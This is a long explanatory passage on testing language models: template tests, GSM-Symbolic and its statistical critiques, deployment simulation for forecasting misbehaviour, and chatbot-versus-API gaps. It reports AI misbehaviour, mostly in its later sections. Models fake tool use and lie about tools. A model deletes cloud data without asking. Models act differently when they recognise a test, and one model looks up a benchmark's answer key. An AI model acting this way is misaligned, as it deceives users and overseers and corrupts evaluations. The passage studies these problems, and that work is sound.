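Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to test it in a session of about five hours. The service had many customers, and the team already had its own benchmarks for things like negation and emojis. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20, which revealed many bugs it hadn't known about. The result is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have found bugs by any method.

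The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with some experience in language processing spent two hours testing BERT on duplicate questions. Six had no guidance, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list plus the template tools.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
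| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. With templates, participants wrote about 40 times as many cases per test but found only 0.7 more bugs per person, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. The participants rated the severity of the bugs themselves, though a person who hadn't written any of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

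### Templates for arithmetic problems

GSM1k used questions written by people to test whether models had memorised arithmetic problems. Templates can produce new questions with much less work. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks. Each template has rules that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a number to divide evenly so that toys are shared out whole. They generated 50 versions of each problem, creating 50 test sets of 100 questions.

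A variant called GSM-NoOp adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

The table shows results for seven of the 25 models. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of the model's score across the 50 sets.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With irrelevant remark |
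|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 ± 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 18.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 ± 3.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match problems to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning formally. They also say contamination may explain the higher scores on the original problems.

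### Statistical objections to GSM-Symbolic

A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is larger than most of the drops. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) tested each model separately and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. One of the other four did better on the new problems. Two of the four, the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, have the same average and standard deviation on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions, so those entries may be copying errors.

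In the revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they defend a different test under which most of the drops are significant. They argue that the usual allowance for chance is too generous, because a system that truly understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it.

Neither calculation is quite right for testing whether the original problems were unusually easy for the models. The critics treat the old and new problems as unrelated, although each new problem is a version of an old one, and Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the score on the 100 originals as exact. A simple alternative is to treat the originals as a 51st set. If they were ordinary versions of the problems, a model's score on them would usually fall within two standard deviations of its average on the other 50 sets. Phi-2's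 original score is 3.3 standard deviations above its average and Gemma 2 9B's is 2.6 above, but Phi-3.5-mini's is only 1.7 above. By this measure, some of the drops are probably real and others could be chance.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reached a similar result with a better method. They reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that lets difficulty vary by template. Scores changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, compared with about one expected by chance. The other 12 may still have lost a few points, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

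The new problems also contain larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one published template draws a total between 100 and 500, while the original problem's total is 62. They estimated that the larger numbers in this template alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the arithmetic right by 4.5 points. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers are larger across the whole set. When they allowed for this, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

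Whether an arithmetic slip should count against a model depends on the purpose of the test. The slip is weak evidence of whether the model understood the problem, but anyone who relies on the answer still gets a wrong one.

### Irrelevant remarks and newer models

The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be chance. The dispute is over whether the added remarks are really irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar ones. The models' scores fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer, and kept only the 117 questions where the remark clearly couldn't. On those, the models lost 0 to 2 points,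 which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that recent models can ignore a clearly irrelevant remark in a school arithmetic problem. It's weaker evidence that the original drops came from ambiguity, because the filter removed 88% of the questions and may have removed some fair ones. For example, it excluded a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which many careful readers would ignore. Claude Opus kept 36% of the questions instead of 12% when it did the filtering, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

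### Tests that nobody thought to write

A tester can only write templates for faults that come to mind. Microsoft's team tested whether their service understood hashtags such as "#IHateYou", a test Ribeiro and colleagues hadn't thought of. The CheckList session also led the team to test abilities they had never considered. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that the published sentiment tests check whether changing a person's name affects the answer, but not whether changing an organisation's name does.

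Passing a test can therefore show very little about a model. The three commercial services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

Another weakness is that sentences from one template share a structure, so a model tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. The published sentiment suite has about 68,000 minimum functionality cases, but a 100% failure rate on a thousand sentences from one template may reflect a single fault.

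One mistake by a test's author can also affect every case in it. In a test for duplicate questions, "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" should count as different, but Luz de Araujo and Roth found that such pairs are labelled as duplicates in the published cases. RoBERTa's reported failure rate was 100% both on this test and on a nearly identical one where swapping the names doesn't change the meaning ("Is Nicole related to Heather?"). If the labels had been correct, RoBERTa could only have failed every case in both tests by telling the two kinds of pair apart perfectly and answering backwards every time. It seems more likely that RoBERTa called all the pairs different and that the wrong labels produced its score on the first test.

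### When rewording changes the verdict

Researchers often use templates to measure social bias, because ordinary test sets rarely record the sex or ethnicity of the people they mention. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies by hand without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent results for a wider set of models.

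These results show that a bias score from one set of templates partly measures the wording, so a developer could make a model look more or less biased by choosing different sentences. The models may still be biased.

Negation tests have the same problem. *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tested two sentiment models, DistilBERT and a large RoBERTa model trained on 15 datasets. The table gives their accuracy on five templates that all produce positive sentences.

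| Example sentence | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| This book is not awful | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| I don't think this book is awful | 46.9 | 70.5 |
| I don't find anything awful to say about this book | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| I can't find anything awful to say about this book | 6.0 | 91.5 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't nice | 0.0 | 76.9 |

A tester who used only the first template would conclude that both models handle negation almost perfectly, but the last template alone would suggest that DistilBERT can't handle it at all.

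### Training on the tests

*Checking HATECHECK* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) examines what happens when a developer finds a failure and trains the model on similar cases. HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech detectors. Its creators designed it after interviewing 21 people whose work at non-governmental organisations involves online hate. It covers 29 specific behaviours in 11 classes. One class, negation, includes sentences that use hateful words to reject them.

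Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT first on labelled tweets and then on part of HateCheck, leaving out one behaviour, class or targeted group at a time. Accuracy improved on the behaviours and groups they left out but not on the classes, so the model seems to have learned mainly from closely related cases. Its scores on real tweets fell.

One of those tweets asked for a scholarship and was written with spaces between the letters. HateCheck includes hateful messages written this way, a trick for getting past filters, but no harmless ones, so the extra training taught the model to treat spaced letters as a sign of hate. Before that training, the model gave a 98% probability that the tweet was harmless, and afterwards 1%.

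In their later study, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a reading model on SQuAD and then on CheckList cases. It became nearly perfect on the tests with known answers, but its exact-match score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models trained this way gave the same useless answer to many questions, such as the first word of the passage or a full stop. An invariance test can't detect this failure, because a model that never changes its answer always passes.

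Mixing ordinary SQuAD questions into the second stage of training kept the score at 83.4%. Training on failures can therefore preserve general performance, but a developer needs to check the retrained model on ordinary data and on kinds of test it wasn't trained on.

### Letting a language model look for failures

In 2022, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg used a language model to propose kinds of test, with people working alongside it to find the useful ones. This method, called adaptive testing, produces a wider range of tests than people would write alone, but Zhao and colleagues object that it still takes a lot of human effort.

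Their own method, SynthEval, starts with examples and looks for patterns afterwards. For sentiment analysis, it works as follows:

1. Take five words from each of 100,000 film-review sentences, and have the language model Llama 2 write a new sentence from each set of words.
2. Have both Llama 2 and the model under test classify every new sentence.
3. Rank the sentences by how much the two models' probabilities differ, and keep the top 10,000.
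4. Have people look for patterns in those sentences, write a template for each pattern, and test the model on sentences with known answers.

This produced 12 templates for sentiment analysis. The RoBERTa model scored 92.4% on SST-2 but 10.2% on sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." DistilBERT misclassified every sentence that said "I was blown away by this book", presumably because it took the phrase literally. For detecting toxic language, the method produced eight patterns. One showed that a RoBERTa detector usually classified harmless complaints such as "This book is awful" as toxic.

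The search depends on the two models disagreeing, so it will miss any fault they share. When they disagree, Llama 2 may be wrong, so people have to check the sentences. These people also noticed that the models often misread irony, but couldn't turn this pattern into a template.

Llama 2 sometimes added random characters to the end of a sentence, which gave Zhao and colleagues the idea for another test. When they added 60 to 70 random characters to toxic sentences, both detectors' accuracy fell below 6%. With only 10, DistilBERT scored 83.7% and RoBERTa 100%, so the failure rate depends almost entirely on how many characters the testers choose to add.

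Newer models can write better test cases, but the cases still need checking. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to avoid ambiguous remarks when it wrote the arithmetic questions for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, but GPT-5.5 still rejected most of the questions. Without that check, the study would have reported a large drop in recent models' scores.

### From a failure to an error rate

If the expected answer is correct, a single failed case proves that the model has a fault. But the failure rate on chosen cases, such as those in HANS, the template test for language inference, doesn't show how often the model will fail in use. If a kind of sentence makes up a share *q* of real inputs and the model fails on a share *f* of those sentences, they add *q* × *f* to the overall error rate.

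RoBERTa fails about 90% of the "I was wrong" sentences. If one review in 500 has that form, the fault adds 0.9/500, or 0.18 percentage points, to the error rate. If one in 20 does, it adds 4.5 points. Finding the actual share requires a sample of what users write. Even then, the estimate could be wrong because the 90% failure rate comes from template sentences. Real reviewers who change their minds usually write more than two short sentences, so the model may have other clues to the right answer.

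Some faults are worth fixing even if they are rare. For example, a system that reads staff records could do harm if it keeps naming a man as the doctor when the text says the doctor is a woman, even if such passages hardly affect its average score.

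## How can a language system be tested on realistic inputs before release?

A company that already runs a chatbot can check its records to see how often users write a given kind of sentence. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which describes a method that uses such records directly instead of templates. In this method, called deployment simulation, they take real conversations with the current model and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

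The method estimates how often a new model will misbehave in use, for instance by writing something hateful or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. It could measure anything a grader can recognise in a reply, but the published results cover only misbehaviour.

### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
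2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 did the grading, with separate instructions for each category.

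Williams and colleagues left out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's programming interface and its coding agent, as well as any with attached files. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what OpenAI's models do, and people who share their data may ask about less sensitive things than people who don't.

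### Did the forecasts beat simpler ones?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. If the new model does worse on these than the old one, this method predicts that the behaviour will become more common. The other method predicts that the rate of each behaviour will stay the same.

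The hard prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so the hard prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7.

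A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. Only one of the two methods was right in eight comparisons, and the simulation was the correct one in six of those. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

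| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low.

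Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but repeating each category's old rate would probably give a high correlation too, because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others.

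Williams and colleagues registered a stricter comparison in advance. If *K* of *N* real replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast's loss is

−[ *K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*) ] / *N*

The loss is low when the observed count was likely under the forecast, and it rises steeply when a behaviour is far more common than forecast. The simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, so it provides no evidence of an overall gain.

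A few common behaviours dominate that average. The simulation lost most on calculator hacking and on fabricated facts, which it predicted would halve but which became more common. It made up much of this loss by correctly predicting that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, a kind of warning that a developer can never get by assuming unchanged rates.

The simulation gave a more accurate forecast than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is partly unavoidable, because the old rate is bound to be a good forecast when little changes.

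The registered test against the hard prompts gave p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the results. They had also revised the forecasts, registering the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and replacing it on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. With the first set, p was 0.13 against the hard prompts and 0.64 against unchanged rates. The strongest evidence for the method is therefore its record on large changes, which comes from a small number of cases.

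### An unrealistic test or different conversations?

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the test environment than in the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Call the resulting rate *S*, the original forecast *F* and the real rate *R*. Then

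*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

*F* and *S* come from the same model in the same environment, so apart from chance, *F*/*S* shows the effect of different conversations. *S* and *R* come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so *S*/*R* shows the effect of the environment.

The environment caused the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have made that behaviour appear at least eight times rarer than it was. They suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed their software.

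This is partly good news, because engineers can fix their own software but can't control what users ask. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, released about three months apart. A major new feature could change conversations far more, and old conversations can't contain requests that people make only once the feature exists.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the median category, they varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Replaying only the most recent conversations may therefore improve the forecasts. The evidence for this is uncertain, because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

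Another remedy is to compare two simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released in July, uses GPT-5.5's conversations to simulate both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports the relative change between them. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the factor cancels out.

Judging by the figures for GPT-5.4, this seems to help only some of the time. The simulated rate of harassment fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. The same calculation improves the forecasts for four of the nine categories with published figures for both simulations, and leaves the other five about the same or worse.

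For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It reported changes as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories it tested. With ten categories, that threshold could produce about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI also checked the environment by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation since making them. To find out whether such forecasts work, a developer has to keep the old version of the simulation running long enough to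 complete the fifth step.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs, which will have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data or leaked passwords.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the responses the tools would have given. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Where possible, it ran the agent's commands on the copied code and returned the real result.

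To test the realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. When the simulator ran without the extra resources, this judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% figure may overstate the simulator's realism. In the tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, that model was the judge and chose the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

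There is some evidence that simulated sessions can also give accurate failure rates, which a convincing session doesn't guarantee. GPT-5.4 misbehaved in simulated sessions at rates roughly within the margin of error of its real ones. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol also took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model.

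OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Some of this drop may be due to graders missing misbehaviour. In the GPT-5.6 tests, graders judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports a decrease in Astra's "monitorability", or how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from that reasoning.

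These simulations measure only misbehaviour, so an unflagged session can still end in code that maintainers would reject. The sessions also come from OpenAI's own programmers, whose work and instructions may differ a lot from those of its customers.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to have their conversations published.

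Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with real rates from ChatGPT. In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. Although that range is wide, the real rates span four orders of magnitude, so WildChat can still be used to separate common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at about the rate seen in use, even though the models that wrote the original replies never did this.

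Williams and colleagues report that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 when based on WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor who used WildChat to compare two similar models would therefore often choose the wrong one.

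WildChat is weakest on behaviour related to agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll identify six such categories, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The exact multiple is doubtful, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. The figure of 37 comes from raw ratios, which become very large when one of the two rates being compared is close to zero. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on a second measure that allows for chance in rare events, so the weakness is probably real.

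A likely reason is that many of the conversations were short. About two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where people use agents far less than in OpenAI's coding product, so the test doesn't show how poorly WildChat would work for testing a coding agent.

An outside auditor usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for replies that conceal uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

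### How many conversations does it take to see a rare failure?

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of replies, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 1 − e^(−*np*)

Sheahan and Carroll had 100,000 replies per model. For a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000, *np* is 3 and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. So if none of the 100,000 replies shows a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000.

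Seeing a failure once gives only a rough idea of how common it is. One case in 100,000 replies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. Finding a failure that nobody is looking for takes more cases, because a single strange reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assume that they will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in their audit. For a behaviour to be almost certain to appear that often in their 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, its rate would have to be about 2.9 per 100,000, which gives about 20 expected cases. Although this sample is seven times as large as the one from WildChat, they could rule out new behaviours only down to about the same rate.

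Little evidence supports the assumption about the audit. Calculator hacking was the only new misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The audit did find it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers ran that test after OpenAI had already discovered it in use.

Even a low failure rate produces many failures at ChatGPT's scale. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, cite more than 900 million weekly users and billions of prompts a day. The table assumes one billion replies a day.

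| Failure rate | Failures per day | Replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 30 million |

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million replies would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million replies, but users receiving a billion replies a day would see that failure a hundred times a day.

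Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations about medication, which make up 1% of the total, and affects 1 in 100,000 replies there. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million. Replaying 300,000 medication conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure, while a random sample would have to be 100 times larger. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01, the share of conversations about medication, would give an estimate of the overall rate. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, as with hand-written tests, and the estimate will be too low if the failure also happens elsewhere.

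### The chatbot around the model

Researchers usually test a model through its API, a programming interface that sends prompts directly to the model. But most people use a chatbot, which adds hidden instructions, safety filters and other software. Wang and colleagues compared the two for seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to each chatbot and to the closest matching API model, five times each, in fresh sessions and within seconds of each other.

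The chatbots scored 3.4 points lower on average than the same models did through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower as a chatbot on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, though in other cases the chatbot did better. The chatbots were also less consistent. Two runs on the same question agreed 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The average correlation between the two rankings of the seven systems was only 0.52. The rankings disagreed mostly where scores were close, as with the near-ties among language models described earlier. On the knowledge test MMLU, all scores were between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, another knowledge test, scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the correlation was 0.96.

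Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of their hidden instructions to the API prompts. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the average absolute accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't close the gap either.

The companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model their chatbots use, so some of the gap may come from different models. That would make little difference to someone who chose a chatbot by its API score. The size of the gap is less certain because, for six of the benchmarks, the team used 858 questions selected from more than 28,000 for being especially good at distinguishing between models. Such questions may also be unusually sensitive to small changes.

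The large environment errors in OpenAI's simulations may have a similar cause, since Williams and colleagues also suspect that the software they tested differs from the software people use. OpenAI can correct this by testing the new model inside the real product's software, but an outside auditor who replays WildChat through an API can't.

Companies that build their own products on a model have to test each product separately. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two medical systems built on the same model, which no test of the model alone could tell apart. One answers a question about drug interactions directly, while the other first has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

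They also compared three models under four sets of instructions, using 180 transcripts. When instructed to help users check the answers, one model rose to the top of the scale for such help, but another showed no measurable change. A company that replaces the model in its product therefore can't assume that its old instructions will still work.

### What people do with the answers

A medical chatbot can answer well when given a complete description of symptoms and still be of little help to someone who leaves out half of them. The revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2026 randomised study by Bean and other researchers. In the study, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with help from one of three language models.

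The models did well on the scenarios by themselves. But people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care, and they were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The participants often gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the suggestions. These were simulated decisions, and someone who is really ill may describe the symptoms more carefully or take more time over the answer.

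Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and others, also summarised there, 50 physicians diagnosed cases using conventional resources, and some could also use a language model. The model performed strongly alone, but access to it didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

Deployment simulation captures some of this, because the replayed messages omit whatever real users forgot to mention. But it grades only the next reply. The old model wrote all the previous replies, so the simulation can't show whether the new model would have asked a better question earlier. It also can't show whether the person understood the advice and followed it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that result concerns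 rates of misbehaviour and is only weak evidence about whether users get what they need.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose measuring how much more a person can achieve with a system than without it. By that measure, the chatbots in the medical study did not help people choose care, regardless of how the models scored alone. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want developers to test people again later without the system, because an assistant that speeds up people's work may leave them less able to do it themselves.

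They cite 28 deployments in fields such as education, healthcare and software in which good test results did not lead to real benefits. In one, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed 67% of cases in use. These examples can't show how common such failures are, but they do show that failures can be severe enough to justify a trial with users before a system makes or guides important decisions.

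### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond to real conversations, simulated ones and several conventional tests. They then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from an evaluation, and had other copies search the first model's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being evaluated. The table gives the percentage of transcripts in each case.

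| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for scheming | 100.0 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.0 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-bench | 100.0 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME mathematics exam | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

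Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means satisfying a task's scoring rule without doing the task properly. The first column shows only that the model can recognise a test if asked, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question. Recognising a mathematics exam doesn't help a model solve the problems. The other two columns are more worrying for safety tests, because they show the model considering who might be checking its behaviour without being asked to.

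On average, the simulated conversations looked as natural to the model as real ones. But most conversations are harmless, so an average over hundreds of thousands could hide a higher rate of suspicion in the few where misbehaviour would matter most.

There is evidence that a model's reasoning about being tested changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed this reasoning, and less often when they added it. Scores on a test that the model recognises can therefore make it look safer than it is.

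Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability score. In a case Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. It worked out which benchmark the questions came from by their unusually specific form, then found the answer key and used it. This has the same effect as contamination, but it happens during the test, so cleaning the training data wouldn't prevent it.

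A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. Anthropic researchers found signs of recognition in Claude's internal activity on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16% of the cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble real use. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the real rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use.

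A tester has to present the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and report the results separately. Running more tests in one setting won't reveal a difference between them, and neither will a single average across both. If half the cases look like tests, a model that misbehaves in all of those and none of the others averages 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves in half of each kind. In real use, the first model would never misbehave, while the second would do so half the time.

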